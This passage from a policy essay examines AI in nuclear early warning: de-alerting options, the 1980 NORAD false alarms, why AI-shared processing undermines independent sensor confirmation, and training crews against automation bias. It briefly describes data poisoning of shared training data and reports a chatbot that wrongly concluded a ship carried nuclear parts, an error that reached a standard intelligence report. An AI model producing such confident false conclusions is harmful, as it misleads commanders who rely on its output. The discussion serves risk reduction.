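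De-alerting only part of the force may also leave countries with the same reasons to launch on warning. Podvig compared the Russian and American arsenals of 2005 with hypothetical ones of 500 alert warheads each. With the smaller arsenals, fewer Russian missiles would have survived an American first strike, so Russian planners who worried about a disarming strike would have had at least as much reason to launch early. The 500 warheads would also be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

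### Podvig's hidden off-alert periods

Podvig proposed taking the entire force off alert most of the time without letting the other side see it. Each country would return its missiles to alert at irregular intervals and practise doing so. An attacker could never know when the missiles were unable to respond, so it would have to assume they were ready. Engineers would need to develop methods that satellites could not observe, which probably rules out using convoys to carry warheads away from silos.

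Podvig separated two aims that earlier proposals had combined, building confidence between rivals and preventing a mistaken launch. Inspections help only with the first, because a missile that cannot fire is equally harmless whether or not a foreign inspector has seen it. Podvig also thought the change was smaller than it sounds, since bombers were no longer on high alert and submarines on patrol were effectively off alert already. It would mainly affect land-based missiles.

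Barrett and colleagues modelled a simple case where a country spends half its time off alert. Risk falls by about a quarter if one country does this and by about half if both do. If both kept their missiles off alert through nearly all calm periods, the result would resemble the second row of the earlier table, with a median of 0.003 instead of 0.009.

If an AI system gave a false warning during an off-alert period, no land-based missiles would be ready to fire, and the error would probably become obvious before crews could prepare them. In a crisis, however, most governments would put their forces on alert and keep them there, so this protection could disappear when false warnings were most dangerous. A country's alert status might not stay secret either. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each country use "red teams", groups who play the adversary, to test whether outsiders can detect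 its status. If one side learned to detect the other's status first, perhaps by using AI to analyze satellite images, it could time an attack for an off-alert period.

### Relying on submarines

A state that trusts its submarines to survive has little need to hurry. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have exploded. Much of the American retaliation would come after the attack anyway, and the deadline at minute 17 exists only because of the silo missiles.

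Global Zero's alternative posture review proposed replacing the combination of land-based missiles, bombers and submarines with five new Columbia-class submarines. Without silo missiles, a president would not have to decide whether to launch them before a reported attack destroyed them, so a false AI report of such an attack would create no deadline. A false report could still frighten a president into launching from the submarines at once, so the change also needs a rule against launching on warning. Relying only on submarines would also put the whole deterrent at risk if AI helped an adversary find them at sea, a possibility ChinaTalk raises.

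A less drastic step is to move submarines away from the rival's coast, which gives the *rival* more time. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, the median annual risk falls from 0.009 to 0.005 if one country does this credibly and to 0.003 if both do. False alarms stay just as frequent, but crews have longer to resolve them. The arrangement creates a new danger, because a state might break it to launch a surprise attack from close range. The rival would also have to believe that the submarines had moved, which is difficult because navies keep submarine positions secret.

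### No first use

A no-first-use policy is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. It would forbid a deliberate first strike, but leaders who believed a false AI warning could launch without feeling they had broken the promise, because they would think they were retaliating. The policy therefore offers little direct protection against inadvertent use unless it defines an attack as a confirmed explosion rather than a report from a warning system.

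The promise could still help indirectly. If a rival believed it, the rival's officers would have more reason to suspect an error, as Petrov did in 1983, when their screens showed an attack. But the rival is most likely to doubt the promise in a crisis, when those officers most need the reassurance.

### The objections and the replies

People have long opposed these ideas. When Blair, Harold Feiveson and von Hippel proposed in 1997 that missiles be taken off high alert, *The Wall Street Journal* responded with an editorial, "Stay on Alert", and an opinion piece from the Livermore weapons laboratory. Opponents have serious arguments, though some are stronger for Russia than for the United States.

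Missile silos are vulnerable because their locations are known. If a state cannot launch the missiles before they are hit, an enemy might see a chance to destroy them, and the state might be tempted to use them first. Podvig acknowledges that launch on warning was meant to remove this temptation by giving even vulnerable missiles a way to survive. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) advise keeping the ability to launch promptly for similar reasons. Their *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study for the Pentagon that Congress had ordered, argues that this ability complicates an enemy's planning and could help the United States restore deterrence after a limited strike, destroy enemy weapons before they are used, or fire its own before losing them.

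Only the last of these clearly requires a launch in the minutes before impact. The response to a limited strike comes after an explosion, and an attempt to destroy an enemy's weapons need not begin with a warning of incoming missiles. Chambers and colleagues also call the American posture "highly survivable", which weakens the case for launching quickly. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of American silo missiles survive a Russian first strike, in addition to the submarines. Russia depends more on land-based missiles, so its planners would have more to lose by waiting.

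The Pentagon study recommends gaining time without giving up the option of a prompt launch, through earlier detection of a rival's preparations, better-prepared advisers, and command links that would survive an attack. Such links would help under any posture, because a president who trusts that an order will get through later has less reason to give it now. Earlier detection is riskier when AI does it, as in the example of the misidentified trucks above.

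The best-known objection to de-alerting is that it could lead to a race to re-alert during a crisis. Suppose both sides store their warheads apart from their missiles. When a crisis begins, one side starts putting its warheads back as a precaution. The other sees the activity, fears an attack on its unready missiles and hurries to catch up. Whichever side finishes first has a brief advantage, and therefore a reason to strike that did not exist while both forces stood ready.

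US and Russian generals quoted by Common Dreams (2015) reply that a state that has given up launch on warning has no need to re-alert, because its surviving forces guarantee retaliation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a similar proposal, in which longer launch times on both sides would remove the incentive to race. This is convincing if both sides can survive a strike with enough forces to retaliate, and if their leaders still believe that in a crisis. Blair therefore favoured starting with unilateral US steps that kept US forces survivable, so that Russia could relax without the United States becoming exposed. Podvig would instead keep each side's alert status hidden from the other, so that neither sees a race begin and each assumes, as it does today, that the other is ready.

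The options also differ in how easily they can be verified. An inspector can count stored warheads, but cannot confirm that a president has given up an option or that software will not restore it. Barrett and colleagues write that a major reason governments have not adopted many de-alerting measures is that alert status is hard to verify. Verification has become harder since then, because New START, the last treaty that provided for inspections of American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. A state can take steps for its own protection without inspections, but it remains exposed to a rival's errors.

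The domestic obstacle may be harder to overcome. American senators from states with missile bases, such as Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, have long defended the land-based force, which brings jobs and contracts. Congress has repeatedly used annual defence acts to bar the Pentagon from spending money on lowering the missiles' alert level. Ending launch on warning is easier to defend to these senators than a submarine-only force, because it would not close any bases. Podvig also expected military institutions to find new justifications for high alert even if relations with Russia improved, and the growth of China's arsenal has since provided one.

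### Where the postures stand

American policy on launching under attack has changed little. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, still the latest, the United States kept the ability to launch under attack but said it did not rely on that ability. In 2006, Podvig quoted almost the same wording from an older policy document. A president therefore already has official grounds for waiting, but the missiles, plans and procedures for a prompt launch remain in place.

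Russia's nuclear doctrine lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack as a ground for nuclear use. A November 2024 revision added mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones that cross the border. This gives warning systems more kinds of object to misidentify, and drones are much more common near Russia's borders than ballistic missiles. Podvig believed that in peacetime Russia did not in practice rely on early warning for a launch, because its planners expected a crisis to come first. If that is still true, most of the danger arises in crises.

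China appears to be moving towards being able to launch faster. In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists described its forces as completely off alert, with warheads stored apart from missiles. The Pentagon's more recent annual reports on the Chinese military describe progress towards "early warning counterstrike", which is close to launch on warning, supported by new silos and warning satellites. This is a rival government's assessment, and China still promises no first use. That promise does not rule out launching on a false warning, because the leader would believe that the enemy had fired first.

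India has argued for the opposite course. On 19 October 2026, its representative told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (News India Times, 2026). India again promoted its resolution on reducing nuclear danger, which it has sponsored since 1998 and which calls for de-alerting and de-targeting. It also offered to make its no-first-use policy a multilateral legal commitment. In 2016, the Union of Concerned Scientists listed India among the states that stored their warheads separately. If it still does, India would give up much less by de-alerting than the countries it is trying to persuade would.

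## Requiring evidence that does not pass through the AI

Extra time before a launch decision helps only if officers have something to check the warning against. If every screen shows the output of one AI system, they could study the screens for ten minutes without learning whether the warning is true. American warning centres have long guarded against faulty sensors with dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor, using different physical signals, must both detect an attack.

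Infrared satellites and radars rely on different physics, so their errors have different causes. Sunlight on high cloud can look like a missile plume to an infrared satellite, but it gives a radar nothing to track. In 1960 a radar picked up echoes from the moon, which has no plume for a satellite to detect. The two sensors' errors are independent if, when there is no attack, a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Using the same machine-learning software to interpret both sensors can destroy that independence, even if the sensors themselves do not change.

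### Who had to see what in 1980

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the false alarms of June 1980, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, gives the fullest public account of the procedure. After the first satellite report, coastal radars would detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars would detect land-based missiles several minutes later.

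The satellites and the main coastal radars sent their data straight to NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon's command centre and that centre's alternate. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis. A duty officer at SAC, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, therefore had two separately calculated displays of any submarine attack. The other sensors sent data only to NORAD, so the other three command posts had to rely on its analysis.

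When a reading looked suspicious, duty officers discussed it in a missile display conference until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. A threat assessment conference added senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and ordered the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would add the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
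|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four threat assessment conferences began with real objects in flight. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine force fired four missiles in training, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. The November 1979 test data and the faulty chip of 3 June 1980 caused the other two. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the congressional audit office (GAO), lists a fifth conference, on 6 June. That is probably a mistake, because the White House memorandum written that afternoon records that the alert did not reach a threat assessment conference.

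The counts suggest that the procedure was much better at dismissing odd sensor readings than errors that arose later in the system, where an AI's errors would also arise. Sensors produced roughly 145 possible threats in those 18 months, and about one in 70 reached a threat assessment conference. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, which would be three to five times over the same period. Two of those errors reached a threat assessment conference. The comparison is rough because NORAD had kept no records of such faults before June 1980.

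### How officers recognised the June alarm as false

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at the command posts had three clues on 3 June that the warning was false. The missiles appeared on the circuit from NORAD but not on the direct feeds from the sensors, their numbers changed in ways that made no sense for a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called the threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference automatically set the Pacific commander's aircraft in motion, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

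An AI error might leave crews with only one of these clues. A model trained on simulated attacks could produce a false attack that looked entirely plausible, and if all four posts used the model, crews at all four would see it. The direct feeds would still expose the error, as long as they did not also pass through the model.

### What NORAD changed

The faulty chip was in the equipment that turned the computers' analysis of sensor data into messages, not in the computers themselves. NORAD could not see what it was sending, so its crew learned of the alarm when SAC telephoned. The routine messages that tested the lines also used the same format as a real attack warning.

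Hart and Goldwater and GAO describe these changes:

- NORAD added software that traced each message through its preparation, to make sure that what went out matched what had gone in.
- A new display showed NORAD's crew what the other command posts were receiving, and NORAD's commander now had to release every warning.
- Line tests no longer used the format of an attack warning. If the equipment sent a real one, an alarm sounded at NORAD.
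- SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert bomber crews at any indication of attack. Under most conditions, they now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version first.
- NORAD built a separate test centre, at a cost of $16 million, to keep test data like that of November 1979 out of the live system.

Only the comparison at SAC gave anyone independent evidence about whether an attack was happening. The other changes usefully made NORAD's own channel less likely to fail, but they would not catch a mistaken AI. Message tracing checks that the message matches the computer's conclusion, so it would let a wrong classification through. The changes also did not end false alarms. Bowsher (1985), the head of the audit office, told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events "have not stopped".

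### What a second sensor adds

A calculation shows how much depends on independence. All the numbers are invented. Before any alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in a million. A sensor reports an attack with probability 0.99 if there is one and 0.0001 if there is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

1/1,000,000 × 0.99/0.0001 ≈ 1/101, or a chance of about 1 per cent.

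Attacks are so rare that an alarm from even a very good sensor is almost certainly false. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also reports an attack, that multiplies the odds of a real attack by 9,900 again, to 98 to 1, or a probability of about 99 per cent.

Now let both sensors feed one AI model, so that the second alarm repeats the first one's error half the time. The second alarm is then about half as likely without an attack as with one, so it only doubles the odds:

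1/101 × 0.99/0.5 ≈ 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

The table shows the same calculation for 100 million occasions, 100 of which are real attacks. It also includes cases where the sensors are less closely linked.

| Evidence | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors, independent | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, sharing 1 error in 1,000 | 98 | 10 | 91% |
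| Two sensors, sharing 1 error in 100 | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Two sensors, sharing half their errors | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

Even a weak link between the sensors' errors makes a double alarm much less reliable. If the second sensor repeats only one in a hundred of the first one's errors, a double alarm is no more likely to be real than false. Officers could not tell from their screens which row of the table applied, because they would see two alarms in every row except the first.

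### Rules that keep the second sensor independent

The most important rule is to keep one channel free of machine learning from the sensor to the leaders' conference, including the message equipment and the display. Radar is the natural choice because it directly measures an object's position and movement, from which conventional software can calculate where the object will land. Because radar confirms a land-based attack late, crews should also get satellite data that no model has filtered.

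A channel without AI would still make mistakes, as the radar that reported the falling rocket body did, but a conventional radar program and an infrared classifier are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. The idea probably won't seem strange to the people who build these systems. Hruby and Miller cite three analysts who expected AI in nuclear systems to consist mostly of hand-written rules, because failure would be so serious.

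Crews also need to see the raw signals. The order given to SAC's duty officers in 1980 is a good model because it made the comparison part of the procedure, so officers did not have to become suspicious before checking.

If a military uses machine learning in both channels, different teams should build the models from different data. Institutions tend to remove such differences. In 1985, NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts still processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. Bowsher listed this as a problem, and the Air Force had yet to resolve about half of it. He was right that unexplained differences are dangerous, since they may be bugs. But if engineers removed every difference, all four posts would be repeating the same calculation. It would be better to explain each difference and keep the deliberate ones.

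Finally, officers should count linked systems that agree as one source of evidence. Two systems are linked if a single fault, data set or mistaken report could make both wrong. In that case, officers should tell the conference that it has only one source. This will matter more as the number of sensors grows. The Pentagon is developing a constellation of at least 300 to 500 missile-tracking satellites, according to GAO (2026). A hundred satellites that all look for heat and run the same software would protect well against the failure of any one of them, but they would still count as one source of evidence of an attack.

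### How independence disappears unnoticed

Two channels can look separate on an organisation chart and still share something that makes them fail together.

| What they share | How both could go wrong | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models learned from the same simulated attacks and misread the same unfamiliar event | Run both on unfamiliar events and count the errors they have in common |
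| Software or equipment | One faulty processor changes both displays | Feed false data into each component and see which displays change |
| Supplier | Two contractors adapt the same commercial model | Make suppliers disclose which models and data they started from |
| Cueing | A satellite alert leads the radar software to accept a weaker echo | Send false alerts and count how often the radar "confirms" them |
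| Briefings | An AI-written report makes officers expect an attack, and a false alarm seems to prove it right | Plant a false report in an exercise and see whether crews count it as evidence |

An attacker can also exploit shared training data. Hruby and Miller describe data poisoning, which is tampering with the examples a system learns from, and note that the damage is often hard to detect until the system makes a mistake. If both models learned from the poisoned examples, they could make that mistake together.

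AI output that reaches nuclear command through briefings is the hardest to police because the systems are not connected. An episode from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, shows how an AI error could enter a briefing. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* retells a CNN report, based on unnamed sources, about an analyst in US special operations who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

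Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked at the report more closely, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The Pentagon has not commented, and CNN could not establish what the cargo was. If the account is accurate, much of the problem was that the report came in a format commanders are used to trusting. A reader would also have had no way to tell that the conclusion came from one chatbot and not from two kinds of intelligence that agreed.

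In the invented example, if a report like this persuaded warning officers that the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million, one false alarm would raise their estimate to about 91 per cent. That is nearly as high as it should be after alarms from two independent sensors.

Testers can measure how far two channels are linked by planting errors in one and counting how many appear in the other. If they planted 300 independent false alarms and none appeared in the other channel, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 errors carried over. The table shows that a limit of 1 in 100 is not good enough. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 planted alarms, which is still realistic for automated tests. Testers should run these tests on a separate copy of the system. The alarm of 6 June 1980 occurred because NORAD was running its live system in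 the same configuration as three days earlier, hoping to reproduce the fault.

### What independence costs

Waiting for a second sensor takes time, and sometimes that sensor will miss a real attack. In the invented example, one sensor detects 99 attacks in 100, but two sensors both detect only 98, and all three would detect only 97. A deliberate attack on the sensors would be worse, because an enemy that blinded the radars could prevent the second confirmation from arriving. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts early in a war.

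Ordinary faults can also disable radars, so the loss of one should not count as confirmation of an attack. The rule is therefore much easier to accept for a state whose forces can survive a first strike.

Disagreement between channels can confuse crews, and those busy tracing a contradiction may overlook something new. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June data were false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

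The AI-free channel also needs maintenance, which could easily be neglected. By 1985, parts of NORAD's computer system were becoming obsolete and hard to maintain. The Pentagon had promised replacements by 1987, but Bowsher reported that they would not be ready until 1992 at the earliest. A channel without machine learning does not have to run on old computers, but someone has to keep paying for new ones. Standardising on one system worked poorly for NORAD, even though it looks cheaper. NORAD's superiors made it use the military's standard command computers, which were unsuited to the job. GAO blamed this decision and fragmented management for an upgrade that ran five years late.

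### Whether AI fusion is safer than separate channels

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors before interpreting it. Agahi argues that AI could better distinguish attacks from false alarms by combining infrared comparisons with other sensor data and intelligence. Peck reports that the Pentagon wants threat-tracking software for missile defence that would go further and look for patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone".

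There is a good argument for having software combine the sensors' raw data. Separate channels reduce each sensor's data to a verdict and lose the detail. A faint heat source and a faint radar track might each be too weak to report, but together they are strong evidence if they match in place and time. In theory, software given the exact rates at which the sensors err, individually and together, could never do worse than people comparing verdicts. It could also detect immediately when satellite and radar data conflict.

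Nobody has that knowledge, though. Joint failures are the rarest events in the system, and Hruby and Miller note that there is little data even on single failures of early warning, so designers would have to simulate them. The fusion software also adds its own errors. Suppose it combines the two independent sensors from the example perfectly, except that once in a million occasions its own error produces a false report of an attack. Over 100 million occasions, it would report 98 real attacks, one false attack because both sensors erred at once, and 100 false attacks because of its own errors. The chance that a reported attack was real would fall from 99 per cent to 49. To avoid most of that loss, the software would have to produce a false report no more than about once in 100 million occasions, and demonstrating such a rate would take some 300 million trials without a failure.

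Separate channels would let a crew see that neither sensor supported an attack the AI had invented, whereas a crew with only the fused picture would have a confidence score and no way to check it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants high-confidence notifications even when the data are degraded. This could make the problem worse, because degraded data should usually make an assessment less confident.

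Fusion software is therefore probably safer when it supplements separate channels than when it replaces them. It could prompt a conference, point crews to a faint signal or flag a contradiction, but it should not count as one of the two independent sources, because all its evidence comes from the sensors. For the same reason, its dismissal of an alarm should not count as independent evidence. If both separate channels still show an attack, crews should pass the warning up the chain of command with the software's disagreement attached.

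## Training crews to trust a machine's warning the right amount

A channel without AI protects a warning centre only if the crew looks at it and believes what it shows, as officers did with the direct sensor feeds in June 1980. A crew that has spent years with very accurate software might never open such feeds, or might look at them and still believe the software.

Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when an officer passes on a machine's false attack report. This is the more direct route to an inadvertent launch. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an officer might overlook a failed radar because the software gave no alert, and the crew may then misread the empty radar screen. Crews can also trust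 a machine too little and reject correct output. Training therefore has to reduce both forms of automation bias without teaching crews to dismiss every alert.

### How a good aid weakens the people who use it

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

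| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The middle row is the last row minus the first. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. They thought the aid made mistakes, guessing on average that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

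The aid improved the total score, adding about 11 correct responses where it worked and losing about 6 where it failed. It was therefore worth having unless the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as serious as those it prevented. In nuclear warning, the ratio could be far higher, because passing on a false attack report could contribute to a war, while mislabelling a routine space launch may only embarrass an officer.

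The more a system helps while it works, the worse people tend to do when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the bigger the tree, the harder it falls. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), suggest that each piece of correct advice could raise trust, leading people to check a little less, and then less still when nothing bad happens. A more reliable system lets this continue for longer before an error interrupts it.

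Their own experiment supports only part of this account. In it, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, using software that diagnosed faults and eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Among students who had never seen the software fail, trust ratings rose as correct diagnoses accumulated. But 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with 3 of 22 after twenty. The groups were too small to show that longer experience helps, but there was no sign that it hurts. The longest sessions lasted only two hours, though, while a warning officer might see a year of correct output before the first serious error.

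### Telling people about the problem

The easiest remedy is to warn people, and its results are modest. In a second experiment, Skitka put 144 students in the same simulator, alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and told another that they had to. A third group had a short lesson on the tendency to rely too much on automated aids, the two errors it causes and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

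The lesson worked best, though students who had it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 per cent), compared with 3.84 for those who had only learned that checking was possible. Students who were ordered to check followed an average of 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. The word on the screen had no measurable effect, perhaps because it appeared beside every instruction and so did not show which one was wrong. Adding a second crew member did not help either. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

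Learning more about AI may not steadily reduce people's tendency to over-trust it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

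If the same curve applies to officers, a half-day introduction to AI could turn mild scepticism into too much trust. This is an inference, because the experiment compared different people and did not test the same people before and after training. It still suggests that a course should cover more than how machine learning works and what it can do. Officers also need to see the errors their own software makes, such as labelling sunlit cloud as a missile plume, and practise recognising them in the sensor images.

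Kania argues that operators may need specialised career tracks and more technical understanding of where the algorithms are likely to fail. Postings would then have to last long enough for officers to gain that understanding. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. A warning centre could make officers pass a test of this understanding before their first shift and again after every major software update, since an update can change how the system fails.

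### Letting the machine fail in practice

People learn more from a machine's errors than from being told that errors are possible. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students and a version of the spacecraft simulation. The experimenters told all the students that the software might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the software also missed two of the ten faults during training. The experimenters gave feedback after each training unit to make sure the students noticed the misses.

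In the test, the software worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Only 18 per cent of the students who had practised with such misses failed to notice in time, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only been warned. When the software later missed another fault, 18 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second failed to notice in time. The second group had apparently learned more from experiencing one miss than from the warning.

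But the practice did not help the students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the software gave one at the end, 74 per cent of them followed it, and the two groups did about equally badly. In an earlier study from the same Berlin laboratory, wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them watch the system more closely when there was no alert. A warning crew therefore needs practice with both false reports and missed events.

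False alarms and misses also seem to affect trust differently. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, studied this with a simulated drone collision-avoidance task because it was unclear whether one kind of error is simply easier to notice. Either way, noticing errors matters in training, because a crew that never learns a planted missile was missed will come away trusting the software more.

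The most encouraging result on false reports comes from an experiment in which Reichenbach and colleagues gave half of their students a wrong diagnosis from the software at the start of the session. At the end, 2 of these 44 students followed another wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the software fail. The early failure sharply lowered the first group's trust ratings, which recovered only partly. But they checked more of the relevant data than the other group, about 97 per cent instead of 92, and took no longer to decide, which looks more like better checking than blanket suspicion. The experiment did not settle the matter, because it did not measure how often students refused correct advice.

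People can also open the right data and still fail to check it properly. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the data they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked at the data without properly taking it in. So a log showing that a warning officer opened the sensor images is weak evidence that the officer examined them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as novices. This seems to contradict the Berlin results, which Manzey helped produce. The two are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated, because training could still make errors less frequent. A warning centre needs to know whether training can reduce the error rate enough to matter.

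With the error rates of Reichenbach's students in the earlier invented calculation for a more accurate AI, the yearly risk of a mistaken launch would be:

- without an earlier failure: 10 × 0.001 × 0.205 × 0.1, or about 1 in 4,900
- with an earlier failure: 10 × 0.001 × 0.045 × 0.1, or about 1 in 22,000.

The older software in that example carried a risk of 1 in 10,000, so a single bad experience would determine whether the AI doubles that risk or more than halves it. This estimate is uncertain. Even if the true error rate after training were 1 in 10, at which the AI and the older software would be equally risky, a group of 44 would make two errors or fewer about one time in six.

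### Changing what officers see, and when

Officers could also judge the evidence before they see the machine's answer. When software detects something, the screen would show the raw images and mark the place, but leave out the classification and the confidence score. The software's answer would appear only after the officer had recorded a judgement. In Skitka's first experiment, students without an aid missed about 3 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce, while students with an aid missed 41 per cent. People evidently can see such events when they have to look for themselves. But the unaided students did worse on the other events, so the officer should still see the machine's answer afterwards.

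This is a reason to expect the method to work, but it does not measure how well the method works in a warning centre. The method takes time, though an officer who already has three minutes to review the images would lose only a little. Officers could also trust the machine too little if they become attached to their first judgement and defend it when the machine is correct. Sending both judgements to the leaders' conference limits that danger. The method does not address omission errors, because officers are prompted to make a judgement only when there is an alert. To catch those errors, a crew would need to search the sensor data regularly with the software switched off at one desk.

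Displaying a machine's uncertainty could help if its confidence scores are low when it is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* reports that people's decisions changed with whether the researchers described an aid as highly competent or less competent. A confidence score is a similar description, repeated with every alert. If the software gives an unfamiliar event a score of 97 per cent, displaying that score makes a crew more likely to commit the commission error of acting on a false warning. Showing whether the software has been tested on similar events, or whether its previous attack reports were correct, would be more useful. Every report of a nuclear attack on the United States has so far been false, which is a reason to doubt a score of 97 per cent. But constantly displaying that record might also lead a crew to dismiss a real attack.

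Explanations have a similar weakness, because they come from the system whose answer is in doubt. The students who looked at the information but didn't take it in already had all they needed, and machine-written reasoning would have given them one more thing to skim. An explanation is more likely to help if it gives the officer something specific to check. An officer can't test "Missile plume, high confidence." If the display instead shows that a rising missile should have moved, for example, 20 pixels since the last image, the officer can compare the images and see that five spots along the edge of a cloud have not moved. Conventional software could calculate the actual distance.

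CSET compared the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and found that both carried risk, and that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. A warning centre should therefore test each proposed display on its own crews, with planted errors, before adopting it. A confidence score or explanation that makes officers faster and happier could also make them worse at catching false reports.

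### Holding officers accountable

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether telling airline pilots that they would have to answer for their decisions made them more careful. The pilots flew simulated flights that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. Telling them this had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

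This comparison came after the experiment, and it does not establish that feeling accountable made the pilots careful, since careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Skitka found a related pattern in her first experiment, where students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Making an officer formally responsible doesn't ensure that the officer feels responsible. Officers might feel more responsible if they regularly made their own judgements and saw them reach the people who decide, which is another reason to have them judge first. Punishing mistakes is a poor substitute, because officers would learn to avoid whichever kind of error was punished.

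### A training cycle for a warning crew

The experiments support a cycle of instruction, practice and testing, although no one has tried this exact version:

1. Crews first work through a set of events without the software, which shows how well they can read the sensor data themselves.
2. They have a lesson on commission and omission errors, with examples of how their own software fails.
3. They practise with planted false reports and planted misses, and learn the right answer after each session.
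4. Some weeks later, they take a graded exercise without knowing which events contain errors.
5. Single planted errors follow at irregular intervals, in what otherwise look like routine drills.

All of this should happen on a separate copy of the system, to avoid repeating the accident of November 1979.

The right share of planted errors is a compromise. If errors are too rare, crews get no practice, and if they are too common, crews learn that the software is usually wrong. Bahner and colleagues used two errors in ten events, which is a reasonable starting point. A graded exercise of 30 events could look like this:

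| Event | Number | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Test launches, space launches and debris that the software identifies correctly | 21 | Agree |
| Simulated attacks that the software reports correctly | 3 | Confirm |
| False attack reports | 3 | Reject |
| Simulated attacks that the software misses | 3 | Find them in the sensor data |

Half of the attack reports in the exercise are false, so a crew that accepted every report, or rejected every one, would be wrong half the time. In reality, almost every attack report is false. Instructors need to explain this difference, or crews may expect the same odds in the warning centre.

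A centre should record the two error rates that matter most, which are the share of false attack reports that the crew accepts and the share of correct reports that it rejects. The

 second rate should be measured separately because practice with false reports may not reduce it. American crews already express no, medium or high confidence in a threat. High confidence in a false report should count as a serious error, while medium confidence might be a reasonable response to ambiguous data.

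A fall in the number of false reports accepted proves little by itself, since blanket suspicion would have the same effect. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study such judgements, offers a way to separate the two:

d′ = z(share of real attacks confirmed) − z(share of false reports accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means the crew is better at telling real attacks from false alarms. If the crew only becomes more reluctant to confirm anything, both percentages fall and d′ stays about the same. The crews in this table are invented.

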